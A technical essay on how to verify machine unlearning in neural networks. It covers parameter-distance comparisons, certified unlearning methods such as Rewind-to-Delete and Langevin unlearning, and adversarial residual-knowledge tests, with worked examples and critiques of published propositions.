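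Reordering units also does not correct for the rescaling of ReLU units. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes normalising the weights and then comparing activation regions, the sets of inputs for which the same units are switched on. This is closer to comparing what the networks compute than to comparing their parameters.

Alignment also doesn't help when the forget data determined which minimum the model reached. In the (w² − 1)² example, changing w to −w leaves the retain loss the same but changes the forget term from −2 to +2. A tester who treated the two minima as equivalent would miss the only effect of the forget data. Reordering hidden units avoids this problem because it preserves the model's output for every input.

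### Close parameters, different behaviour

A small distance between parameters doesn't guarantee similar behavior either. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) prove in Theorem 1 of *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that two networks can be arbitrarily close in parameters and test error but far apart in adversarial error. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with a small perturbation. If the test errors are within α of each other, the adversarial errors can differ by at least 1 − 2α. The two networks can also differ completely in fairness. One can be equally accurate on two groups of inputs while the second network is right on one group and wrong on the other.

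The proof uses linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. A small version of the construction has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and eleven layers. Every layer after the first multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2, and the label is the sign of the final sum. The networks differ only in the first layer, where the weight on x₂ is 0 in one and 0.01 in the other. Ten doublings turn 0.01 into 10.24, so the networks compute

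sign(x₁) and sign(x₁ + 10.24·x₂)

Nearly all the data consists of the points (1, 0), with a positive label, and (−1, 0), with a negative one. Both networks classify these correctly. With a radius of τ = 0.1, an attacker can change (1, 0) to (1, −0.1). The second network's sum is then 1 − 1.024 = −0.024, so its label flips. The first network's label stays the same because it doesn't depend on x₂. A rare group of points consists of (1, −1), with a positive label, and (−1, 1), with a negative one. The second network misclassifies all of these, which produces the fairness gap.

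One might suspect a trick of scale. Shrinking all the weights of a linear network leaves its labels unchanged, so any two such networks can come within any chosen distance of each other if both become tiny. The proof in the appendix doesn't rely on this. Apart from the one weight that differs, the first-layer weights on each input stay at 1. What the proof requires is that the later layers amplify one direction more than the others. If d is the distance between the networks, m the number of inputs and ℓ the number of layers, the ratio in each later layer must be at least

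((m − 1)/(dτ))^(1/(ℓ − 1))

In the example, the total amplification has to be 1,000-fold, which takes a ratio of only about 2 in each of ten layers. (The theorem and its proof disagree about which of the two networks is the fragile one, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

The theorem therefore does not depend on tiny weights, but it shows only that such pairs exist. Goel and colleagues constructed the networks and the data by hand, and did not get the networks from training or unlearning. The closer the two networks are in parameters, the more their later layers have to amplify. If the later layers in the example stayed fixed, a first-layer weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would be harmless, because changing each input by up to 0.1 could then move the sum by at most about 0.11, and flipping the label of (1, 0) takes a change of 1. The theorem rules out a single distance that is safe for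 every network. A tester who also has a limit on how much the layers amplify can still draw conclusions from a small distance.

Goel and colleagues add that closeness to a retrained model isn't necessary for forgetting either. A freshly initialised network contains no information about the forget set, but it can be very far from a retrained one. These arguments led them to test unlearning with deliberately mislabelled data instead.

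### How many models would a full comparison need?

The (ε, δ) definition compares distributions, so differences between seeds would not matter if a tester could train enough models. But checking even one property takes many models. If none of n retrained models has the property, the tester can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Lowering this limit to 0.0001, the δ in Guo and colleagues' noise example, takes about 30,000 retrained models. Lanyon and colleagues' image classifiers took about 16 to 22 minutes each to train on average, so training 30,000 would take roughly eleven to fifteen months of computing.

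The definition covers every possible property, and the number of properties grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Suppose the tester records only whether each parameter is positive or negative. With 30 parameters, there are about a billion patterns. Suppose also that retraining produces all of them equally often, while unlearning produces only half of them, and the tester doesn't know which half. As in the (w² − 1)² example, δ must be at least 0.5. But the tester can't tell a sample of unlearned models from a sample of retrained ones until some pattern appears twice. A repeat becomes likely only after tens of thousands of models, roughly the square root of the number of patterns. With a million parameters, it would take about 10^150,000 models.

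This is a worst case. Real training doesn't scatter models evenly, and a tester who knows which property to look at needs far fewer retrained models. In the (w² − 1)² example, ten retrainings would produce at least one model at −1 with 99.9% probability.

### What "intractable" can fairly mean

Goel and colleagues call comparing distributions of models "intractable". Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, call methods that work in parameter space "prohibitively expensive" because some of them compute the Fisher information matrix to find the parameters that matter for the forget set. For a network with 10 million parameters, the full matrix has 10^14 entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Both phrases are fair descriptions of the computing resources required, but neither paper proves that checking for forgetting is computationally hard.

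Of the difficulties above, only finding the best ordering of hidden units has been proven computationally hard. Fast approximations exist for this alignment problem, and even a perfect ordering would not remove the differences due to the choice of minimum and the random seed. The number of models needed for a full comparison is a statistical limit, so faster computers can shorten each retraining but not reduce how many are needed.

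More computing power doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by duplicate parameters and multiple minima. The two orderings of the same function are still √10 apart, and the gradient at w = 1 is still 0. More computing power helps only partly with seed variation, since more runs give a better average but don't single out one retrained model as the right reference.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use this ambiguity. They construct a curve through parameter space from the original model to one that another method has already roughly unlearned, and treat every model along a stretch of the curve as an acceptable unlearned model. They choose among these models by their accuracy on the forget set and the retain set.

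## Can a guarantee about the algorithm replace a check of the finished model?

Bourtoule and colleagues noted that models trained on different data can also end up with the same parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes from this that a model's final parameters can never prove it has forgotten data, and that unlearning can be defined only in terms of the algorithm that produced the model.

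### One model, two histories

Each training step moves the parameters according to the average gradient of a batch, so two batches with the same average gradient have the same effect. Suppose a model is a single number w with the loss ½(w − x)² for each data point x, and the data are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average gradient of a batch is w minus the batch's mean. The batches {1, 7} and {3, 5} both have mean 4, so from any starting point they lead to the same new w. If someone asks the operator to remove 7, a model trained on {1, 7} is already identical to one trained on {3, 5}, which never used 7. Under a definition based only on the parameters, the operator has unlearned 7 without doing anything.

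The gradients of a real network have many components and rarely match exactly, but their averages get closer as batches grow. If single-example gradients have total variance v, the chance that the average gradient of a batch of b examples is more than r from the overall mean is at most v/(br²). With v = 1 and b = 1,000, at most 10% of batches are more than 0.1 from the mean, so at least 81% of pairs of independent batches have averages within 0.2 of each other. In experiments with a small network and handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found that with batches of 1,000, training steps with and without a given image could agree to about a millionth.

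Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, some datasets produce training runs that a completely different dataset can match within that tolerance at every step. They say they have not worked out what these datasets look like, and an unusual example with a large gradient may have no close match. They also apply the argument to records of a training run, which list the intermediate parameters and the batches. Such a record shows that a run is plausible but not that it took place.

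### Does the argument defeat comparisons of distributions?

Suppose training in the example is one step with a step size of 1, so w ends at the mean of a random batch of two numbers. With all four numbers, there are six equally likely batches, and w ends at 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 or 6. Without the 7, there are three equally likely batches, and w ends at 2, 3 or 4. The chance of ending at 4 is one third in both cases, so a final w of 4 provides no evidence about whether training used the 7.

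The distributions still differ, because training with 7 ends at 5 or 6 a third of the time and training without it never does. If the operator leaves the model unchanged after the request, δ must be at least 1/3, however large ε is. Doing nothing therefore doesn't count as unlearning under the (ε, δ) definition.

Thudi and colleagues think their argument extends to distributions. They point out that one could change how often retraining picks each batch until it produces the same distribution of models as the original training. But the required frequencies depend on the original data, including the removed example. Guo and colleagues' definition doesn't allow this adjustment because it fixes the training algorithm. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows any reference algorithm that uses only the retain set and is the same for every possible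 forget set, which rules out one tuned to a particular removed example.

The argument shows that unlearning can't be defined by whether one particular model could have come from retraining, as Cao and Yang define it. It doesn't rule out comparing distributions of models, but a distribution is a property of an algorithm, and a finished model is only one draw from it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone still has to verify that the operator ran the certified algorithm.

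### Rewind-to-Delete

Certified unlearning for nonconvex losses doesn't measure how far a model is from a retrained one. The designers of a method prove in advance that unlearning and retraining can't end more than some distance Δ apart, and the method adds enough noise to hide a gap of that size. For ε up to 1, it is enough to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

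to every parameter. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, limit the gap by returning to an earlier point in training:

1. The operator trains for T steps of gradient descent on all the data, saves the parameters K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final parameters before using the model.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the operator loads the saved parameters.
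3. The operator takes K steps on the retain set.
4. The operator adds fresh noise to the result.

If K = T, this is full retraining. The one-parameter model with retain loss (w² − 1)² and forget term −2w shows why rewinding helps. Starting from w = −0.5, retraining leads to −1, while training on all the data moves w past 0 to about 1.19. If the operator rewinds to a point before w crossed 0, training on the retain set also leads to −1. Training from a later checkpoint leads to 1, and the noise would have to mask a gap of 2 between the two models.

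The proof compares unlearning with a retraining run that starts from the same parameters, so differences between seeds don't affect the comparison. Suppose the operator removes m of n examples and uses step size η. The theorem requires two limits that hold for every parameter setting. G limits the length of any single example's gradient, and L, the smoothness constant, limits how fast that gradient can change as the parameters move. When m is small, η can be at most about 1/(2L).

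Up to the checkpoint, the original run uses the removed examples and the retraining run doesn't. Each step adds at most 2ηGm/(n − m) to the gap and multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + ηLn/(n − m). After the checkpoint both runs use only the retain set, so the data add nothing new, but each step can still multiply the gap by 1 + ηL. Together this gives

Δ = (2mG/(Ln)) · [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K

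With a strongly convex loss, training on the retain set would bring the two runs closer together, and the noise needed would shrink exponentially with K. Without convexity, the runs may move further apart. The last factor accounts for this, so the noise needed shrinks very slowly as K grows.

### What the constants imply on the eICU data

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on eICU, a database of intensive-care admissions. They trained a network with 136,386 parameters to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for more than a week. Training used 94,449 records and made 78 passes through them in batches of 2,048, which is about 3,600 steps. The forget set was the records of a random group of patients, about 1% of the total. They report the constants L = 0.2065, G = 0.5946 and η = 0.01.

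For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a σ of about 505 without rewinding and about 410 after rewinding 74% of the training. Weights in a network like this are usually well below 1, so noise this large would make the model useless. σ is this large because the limit on the gap grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 78 full-batch steps, a 74% rewind would need a σ of only about 0.013, but that is probably far too few steps to train the network at this step size.

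The constants are estimates. Mu and Klabjan took G from the largest batch gradient in training, but a batch average can be much smaller than the largest gradient of a single example. They estimated L from 100 small random changes to the trained parameters, although the theorem needs a limit that holds everywhere. The printed formula for this estimate is also inverted, dividing the change in parameters by the change in gradient. The theorem also assumes full-batch training, which the experiments only approximated with large batches.

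The main comparison used σ = 0.01 for every certified method, about 1/40,000 of the value the formula requires for ε = 1 after a 74% rewind. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that they got reasonable accuracy only at very high ε, where ε is a relative scale with no specific theoretical meaning. The results below are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random long stay above a random short one, so guessing scores 0.5. SCRUB is an uncertified method that increases error on the forget set while trying to preserve performance on the retain set.

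| Model | AUC on removed patients | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without noise | 0.7451 | 0.7322 |
| Rewind-to-Delete, 10% rewind | 0.7444 | 0.7327 |
| Rewind-to-Delete, 74% rewind | 0.7439 | 0.7326 |
| Retrained, without noise | 0.7447 | 0.7321 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.7463 | 0.7337 |
| SCRUB | 0.7450 | 0.7322 |

Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop on the removed patients as better forgetting. If the standard is instead closeness to the retrained model, SCRUB does better than the 74% rewind, whose drop was three times the retrained model's. All these differences are tiny because the network already treated the removed patients much like any others before unlearning. A membership inference attack scored between 0.504 and 0.515 on every model, including the retrained one. The eICU results are therefore weak evidence about whether the method removes information, but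 they show that rewinding saves time. Training took 231 seconds, and unlearning with a 23% rewind took 58.

### Other ways to get a certificate

In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) add noise at every training step and pull the parameters back whenever they leave a ball of radius R. The noise can move the model from one minimum to another, so after enough steps the distribution of models depends only on the data, not on the starting point. In principle, this solves the problem of multiple minima. To unlearn, the operator continues the same noisy training on the retain set, which moves the distribution toward the one that retraining would produce. Chien and colleagues prove that the remaining difference shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

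The guaranteed rate can be extremely slow for a nonconvex loss, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with R² divided by the variance of the noise. If R is about 1 and the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the theorem guarantees a noticeable reduction only after more than 10^170 steps. Actual training may converge much faster than the theorem guarantees. Chien and colleagues call the bound too loose for practical use, and they ran their experiments on logistic regression, which is convex.

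A single Newton step can also be adapted to networks. The ordinary step divides by the curvature, which can be zero or negative when the loss is nonconvex. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction and train the model under the constraint that its parameters have length at most C. They prove that the result is at most

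2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

from the retrained model, where M limits how fast the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature at the original model. The basic theorem assumes that training found the best parameters within the constraint, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to training that stopped early.

If λ_min is zero or negative, this limit is at least 2C. Any two models that satisfy the constraint are already within 2C of each other, so the theorem gives no tighter limit than the one that holds for the original model before the Newton step. Mu and Klabjan similarly note that an algorithm that output arbitrary parameters within the constraint could get a certificate with noise of the same order. In their eICU comparison, they set C = 10 for this method, so σ would have to be at least 97 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The Newton step may well land much closer to the retrained model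 than the theorem guarantees, but that wouldn't reduce the noise the certificate requires.

Koloskova and colleagues have the strongest practical results of these methods, and they don't need to know the smoothness constant. They first shrink the original parameters to a fixed maximum length. Then they take noisy training steps on the retain set, shortening any gradient longer than a limit C₁. With step size γ, the gradients can move two runs apart by at most 2γC₁ per step, whatever the loss function. After enough noisy steps the guarantee holds, and the operator can continue ordinary training on the retain set without weakening the guarantee. The reference is a model trained on the retain set and then put through the same noisy procedure.

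With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a network with 20,000 parameters reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 passes through the data and 50% in 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 passes. In one run, the method halved the old parameters at each of 30 steps, which reduces their direct contribution by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then exceeded that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary training. This kind of removal is close to starting again, although Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to useful information that survives from the original model.

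The savings were smaller in a larger test. Koloskova and colleagues kept a public image network fixed and trained three new layers on top of it. They applied unlearning only to the new layers, but the certificate covers the whole model because the rest is public and doesn't change. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34. The researchers expect difficulties with very large models because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy by adding noise to one subspace of the parameters at a time.

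For some simple networks, researchers can still prove something about the finished parameters. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) study two-layer networks and high-dimensional data. Training tends toward solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin, so they measure how closely an unlearned model meets the mathematical conditions for such a solution on the retain set. A single, properly scaled step that increases the loss on the removed example produces a model that nearly meets them. Unlike (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, this criterion doesn't limit what every possible tester could detect.

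### What an outsider gets

Suppose a person who asked for deletion receives the finished model and a statement that the operator used a certified method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If the statement is true, someone shown either an unlearned or a retrained model, with equal probability, can correctly tell which it is at most about 73% of the time. This limit holds for every test, including those not yet invented. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which is almost no protection.

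The outsider can't confirm the statement from the model, and no single model strictly disproves it, because Gaussian noise can produce any parameter setting with some probability. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the operator proves that a program ran as stated. They add that someone would have to control where the data came from, and that checking the proofs would probably be too demanding for ordinary users, so a regulator might have to do it.

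For someone who can trust the process, a certificate also limits how much forgotten knowledge can return when someone slightly alters the model's parameters. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this limit in *SoK*, first for a model that never learned the data and then for certified models, which are statistically close to such a model. Passing a test on the current model gives no such assurance about nearby parameters.

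Researchers still test the behaviour of certified models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues used membership inference and relearn time, and Mu and Klabjan used membership inference. One reason is that the proof covers an idealised algorithm with known constants, while the experiments use estimated constants and approximate training. Another is that useful accuracy often requires an ε so large that the guarantee rules nothing out, so only measurement can show how much information remains. Tests also let researchers compare certified methods with methods that have no certificate.

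A behavioural test can also expose a false or mistaken certificate. Suppose 5% of retrained models recognise a slightly perturbed copy of a deleted photograph. A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 allows at most 13.6% of unlearned models to do so. If a tester runs the whole procedure many times and finds that 40% recognise it, the constants are wrong, the code has a bug or the operator ran something else. Someone with only one finished model can't estimate that percentage, and a model that recognises the copy might be one of the permitted 13.6%.

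## How does a test on adversarial versions of the removed examples work?

Training on a photograph also changes how a model handles inputs near it. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that it labels differently. As training lowers the loss on the photograph, it tends to push this boundary away from the photograph. An unlearning method may bring the boundary only part of the way back, and a tester who looks only at the photograph itself can miss this.

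Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and outputs "aeroplane" whenever x is above a threshold. The removed photograph is at x = 5. The threshold is 4 in the original model, 4.6 in the unlearned model and 4.9 in the retrained model. All three label the photograph correctly, so forget accuracy shows no difference. But if a tester makes copies spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, the unlearned model recognises 90% of them and the retrained model only 60%. (To recognise an image here means to give it the correct label.)

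A trace can also remain around a removed photograph that the unlearned model gets wrong. Neither model recognises a removed photograph at 4.5, but a change of just over 0.1 is enough for the unlearned model to recognise it, while the retrained model needs more than 0.4. *Are We Really Unlearning?*, an earlier workshop version of Hsu and colleagues' work, reports that such traces often persist near examples the unlearned model no longer recognises.

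### The protocol

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a radius τ and a way of measuring the size of a change, such as the largest change to any pixel value or the total length of the change.
2. Make perturbed copies of each forget example within that radius. Hsu and colleagues make 100 per example.
3. Give the same copies to the unlearned model and the retrained model, and count how often each outputs the correct label.
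4. Compare the two rates, preferably at several radii.

A radius that is too small or too large can hide or shrink the difference between the models. In the threshold example, τ = 0.1 shows no difference because both models recognise everything between 4.9 and 5.1. With τ = 2, the rates are 60% and 52.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points, down from 30. The radius must also be small enough that the original label stays correct. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Hsu and colleagues use radii up to about 0.03 (8/255), which they describe as a common maximum.

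In the random-noise test, τ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, so the copies lie much farther than τ from the photograph. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a total length of about 0.03 × √3072, or 1.7. If the total length were at most 0.03, a typical pixel value would change by only about 0.0005, far less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Radii from different kinds of perturbation therefore can't be compared directly.

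The third step requires a retrained model, but operators use unlearning to avoid retraining. The test is therefore more useful to researchers comparing methods on small benchmarks than to someone checking a large deployed model.

### Noise, errors and recognition

Adding random noise to an example measures what share of the nearby inputs a model classifies correctly. It is a poor way to find a nearby boundary when there are many dimensions, because most of the noise is in irrelevant directions. For an image made up of 3,072 numbers, noise typically moves the image toward any given boundary by only about 1/55 of the noise's length. As a result, 100 random copies can all fail to cross a boundary that a deliberate search would easily reach.

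A search for errors, such as FGSM or PGD in its usual form, changes the image to raise the loss on the correct label. It measures the distance to the nearest mistake. For the photograph at 5, that distance is 0.4 for the unlearned model and 0.1 for the retrained model. The unlearned model's extra resistance to attack would normally be a good property, but here it is a trace of the removed photograph.

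A search for recognition instead lowers the loss on the correct label, to test whether a small change is enough to bring the right answer back. In *RUB*, Xuan and Li (2025) use a version that looks for a perturbation to make the unlearned model's output match the original model's output on the unperturbed image. They removed one whole class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. After one unlearning method, which pushes many weights toward zero, the model recognised none of the removed images. With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it recognised 98.3% of them. The retrained model stayed at 0%, even when the perturbation limit was doubled.

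Comparison with the retrained model makes this result informative. An attacker can often steer an ordinary classifier to a wrong label, so success against the unlearned model alone might show only that the network is easy to manipulate. The contrast is clear here because the retrained network never saw an example of the removed class. If an operator removes only half the aeroplanes, the retrained model still learns the label from the other half, and a search may succeed on nearly every image in both models. A tester could then compare the smallest perturbation that works on each model. Hsu and colleagues suggest this as a direction for membership inference, since a smaller perturbation may indicate that the example was in the training data.

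Xuan and Li also define robust unlearning as an absolute standard, under which no small perturbation of a forget example may bring the model's output close to the original model's. A model retrained without half the aeroplanes would fail this standard, because it gives the original model's answer on most of the removed ones even without perturbation. The definition suits the removal of whole classes, which their classification experiments test.

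Xuan and Li treat a failed search only as supporting evidence that the trace is gone, because PGD solves a nonconvex problem and may miss a perturbation that exists.

The result also depends on which model the search runs on. Hsu and colleagues create the perturbations on the unlearned model and then give the same copies to both models. This is harmless with random noise, which doesn't depend on the model, but a search for recognition favours the unlearned model because it looks for copies which that model recognises. Suppose a search finds 100 copies that one retrained model recognises, and a second retrained model recognises only 80 of them. The first model appears to hold 1.25 times as much information about the forget set as the second, although neither was trained on it. A search for errors biases the test against the unlearned model instead.

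A tester can measure this bias by repeating the procedure with a second retrained model in place of the unlearned one. Xuan and Li avoid the bias by attacking each model separately. Hsu and colleagues describe their FGSM and PGD attacks as targeted, meaning that the attacks steer predictions toward or away from a chosen label, but they don't name the label they used for the measurements. It is therefore unclear whether they measured errors or recognition.

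### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues summarise the comparison in one number. Take a forget example x with correct label y, an unlearned model m and a retrained model a. The residual knowledge around x is

r_τ(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

where x′ is a random perturbed copy of x and both models stay fixed. To estimate it, a tester draws c copies and divides the number that m recognises by the number that a recognises:

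r̂_τ(x, y) = (number of i with m(x′ᵢ) = y) / (number of i with a(x′ᵢ) = y), for i = 1, …, c

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the estimated ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.13, treating the two counts as independent. Using more copies reduces this error but doesn't measure how much the ratio would change with another training run. The score for a whole forget set is the average of the ratios for its examples.

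A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises copies of the removed example more often than the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues regard this as the main privacy risk. They call a ratio below 1 more tolerable because the unlearned model has lost the ability to recognise the example. But a ratio far below 1 is a sign of over-unlearning, which can also reveal the deleted photographs.

A ratio of 1 means only that the two rates are equal, and different models can have equal rates. Exact unlearning produces a model from the same distribution as retraining, but that model may still differ from any particular retrained model. Hsu and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a ratio of 1 can occur only when m and a are the same model, and to equate this with exact unlearning. They leave the retrained model out of their plot of the ratios because comparing it with itself always gives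 1. A second model retrained with another seed would show how far the ratio can move from 1 by chance.

The ratio is undefined when the retrained model recognises none of the copies, which is normally the case after a whole class is removed. If the unlearned model recognises 90, the formula gives 90/0. If it also recognises none, the formula gives 0/0, even though the two models perform equally. Hsu and colleagues report residual knowledge for removed classes too, but their definition doesn't cover a zero denominator. Reporting the two rates separately, for example 90% and 0%, avoids the problem.

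Very small denominators can also distort the average ratio. Suppose both models recognise 60 copies of each of 99 photographs, but the unlearned model recognises 90 copies of the hundredth and the other model recognises 1. The average ratio is (99 × 1 + 90)/100 = 1.89, which suggests that the unlearned model recognises almost twice as many copies. Adding up the counts before dividing gives 6,030/5,941, or about 1.01.

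### Equal rates, different answers

Alongside residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues define adversarial disagreement, the share of perturbed copies that the unlearned and retrained models label differently. Suppose that, out of 100 perturbed copies of a photograph, the unlearned model labels copies 1 to 60 correctly and the retrained model labels copies 41 to 100 correctly. Each is right on 60, so residual knowledge, the ratio of the two counts, is 1. But the models agree only on copies 41 to 60, so adversarial disagreement is 80%. If they had labelled the same 60 copies correctly and made the same mistakes on the rest, residual knowledge would still be 1, but adversarial disagreement would be zero.

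Hsu and colleagues give bounds that should connect the two measures. With p for the retrained model's recognition rate and r for the residual knowledge, they state that

r·p·(1 − p) ≤ disagreement ≤ 1 − r·p²

For r = 1 and p = 0.6, this gives a disagreement between 24% and 64%. The two cases above, at 80% and 0%, are outside that range.

The proof wrongly assumes independence when it multiplies the two models' separate accuracies to get the chance that both are right on a copy. That would be valid for one fixed copy and two models from independent training runs, but this definition fixes the models and draws the copy at random. Both models face the same copy, and a badly blurred one may be hard for both, which makes their mistakes coincide more often than multiplication predicts. Hsu and colleagues also say disagreement approaches zero as r approaches 1, but their lower bound at r = 1 is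 p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1.

The two models' recognition rates limit how often they can disagree, even without assuming independence. Let q be the unlearned model's recognition rate. The models must disagree on at least |q − p| of the copies, because one is right that much more often. They must both be right on at least p + q − 1 of the copies if that number is positive, so they disagree on at most 1 − max(0, p + q − 1). For rates of 90% and 60%, disagreement is between 30% and 50%. For two rates of 60%, it is between 0% and 80%. A ratio other than 1 therefore proves some disagreement, but the models can still disagree on many copies when the ratio is 1.

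This happens in real networks too. Hsu and colleagues tested an unlearning method called Fisher, which adds less noise to the parameters that matter most for the retain set. The model classified images from five CIFAR-10 classes, and the forget set was 100 images of aeroplanes. The unlearned model recognised 87.4% of the copies with a noise level of 0.0094 and the retrained model recognised 86.6%, but the two models disagreed on 11.9% of them.

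Disagreement alone doesn't show that the unlearned model kept information. If 60% of retrained models recognise a particular copy, exactly one of two independently retrained models will recognise it 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. A tester has to know how often retrained models disagree with each other to tell whether an unlearned model disagrees unusually often.

### Does a certificate fail on adversarial examples?

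Hsu and colleagues argue that (ε, δ) guarantees don't naturally extend to perturbed inputs, and support this with two propositions. The first concerns the adversarial example g(m) that an attack finds for an image by using model m. Proposition 1 supposes that unlearning and retraining are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. It states that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), one of these holds for every set S of inputs:

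Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≤ e^(−2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S]

Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≥ e^(2ε) · Pr[g(a) ∈ S]

This can't be right as written, because if S contains all possible images, both probabilities are 1 and neither inequality holds for any ε above 0. The proof instead compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce one particular model. The attack on that model then contributes the same factor to both sides.

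The probability in Proposition 1 is also an upper limit presented as an exact value. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) proved the underlying lemma in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. If two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, the outcomes whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) have a total probability of at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). The lemma in Hsu and colleagues' appendix also gives a limit, since the probabilities are within this factor with probability at least 1 − 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). Proposition 1 instead gives 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) as the probability that larger differences occur, which doesn't follow from the lemma because the actual probability could be lower or even zero.

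For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the expression is about 5.1%. Exact unlearning satisfies the definition for these and all other values, but the true probability of a larger difference is zero because exact unlearning produces every model with exactly the same probability as retraining. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the expression is about 2, which cannot be a probability.

Hsu and colleagues note that applying any function to two indistinguishable models preserves the guarantee. Running an attack on a model and scoring the result is such a function, even if the attack uses random numbers, so the certificate also covers adversarial examples. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a tester who uses them can still guess correctly at most about 63% of the time. Adversarial examples are still useful for testing methods that have no certificate, or one with an ε too large to rule anything out.

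### Is disagreement inevitable?

Proposition 2 uses a fact about spheres. Take the northern half of an ordinary globe and add a strip along the equator whose width is 0.1 times the globe's radius. The result covers about 55% of the surface. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies close to its equator, so the same strip adds far more. If a set covers at least half of a unit sphere in d dimensions, then the points within distance τ of the set cover at least

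1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2)

of the sphere. With d = 3,072, this is about 84% for τ = 0.03. For τ = 0.1, it is everything except about one part in 7 million. Results of this kind are called isoperimetric inequalities.

Hsu and colleagues rescale all images to length 1, so that they lie on such a sphere. They suppose that the unlearned and retrained models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable and give the same label on at most half of the sphere. Proposition 2 then states that, with probability at least

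2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}

the two models disagree either on the image x or on some x′ within τ of it. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

The argument closely follows a theorem about a single classifier that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They consider a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere, and show that most images from that class are either already misclassified or close to an image with another label. Their condition is mild, because at most one class can cover more than half of the sphere. The condition used by Hsu and colleagues concerns the region where two models agree, and amounts to assuming that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. They say that this is also easy to satisfy with more than two classes, but two good models can agree almost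 everywhere even when there are many classes.

With that assumption, the geometric argument doesn't depend on ε or δ. Because half of the sphere is already in disagreement, at least 84% of it is within 0.03 of a disagreement. The factor 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) makes the stated result much weaker. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this factor is about 0.00003, so the guaranteed probability of the "inevitable" disagreement is at most about 1 in 30,000.

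This factor comes from the same reversed bound as in Proposition 1. The proof also assumes that any two different models give different labels to a given image, although networks with different parameters can give the same label. No such argument could work, because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability limits how much unlearning and retraining may differ but can't force them to differ, since exact unlearning also meets the definition.

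The geometric idea also works with a much weaker premise, because even small regions of disagreement can be close to almost every point. Suppose two models disagree on only 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the sphere is within about 0.052 of a disagreement. (Otherwise, the points farther away would cover more than half the sphere, and everything within 0.052 of them would cover over 99%, leaving less than 1% for the disagreements.) Applying the inequality again to this half shows that over 98% of the sphere is within about 0.102 of a disagreement.

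However, almost every point on the sphere looks like random noise, and photographs make up a tiny part of it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes earlier results of this type as applying to regions that are not negligible under the uniform distribution. Shafahi and colleagues account for real data by multiplying the fraction of the sphere that escapes by V, the highest density of a class relative to a uniform spread. At τ = 0.1, that fraction is about one in 7 million, so the result guarantees nothing if V is more than about 7 million. Proposition 2 has no such factor, so it gives little information about a particular forget set.

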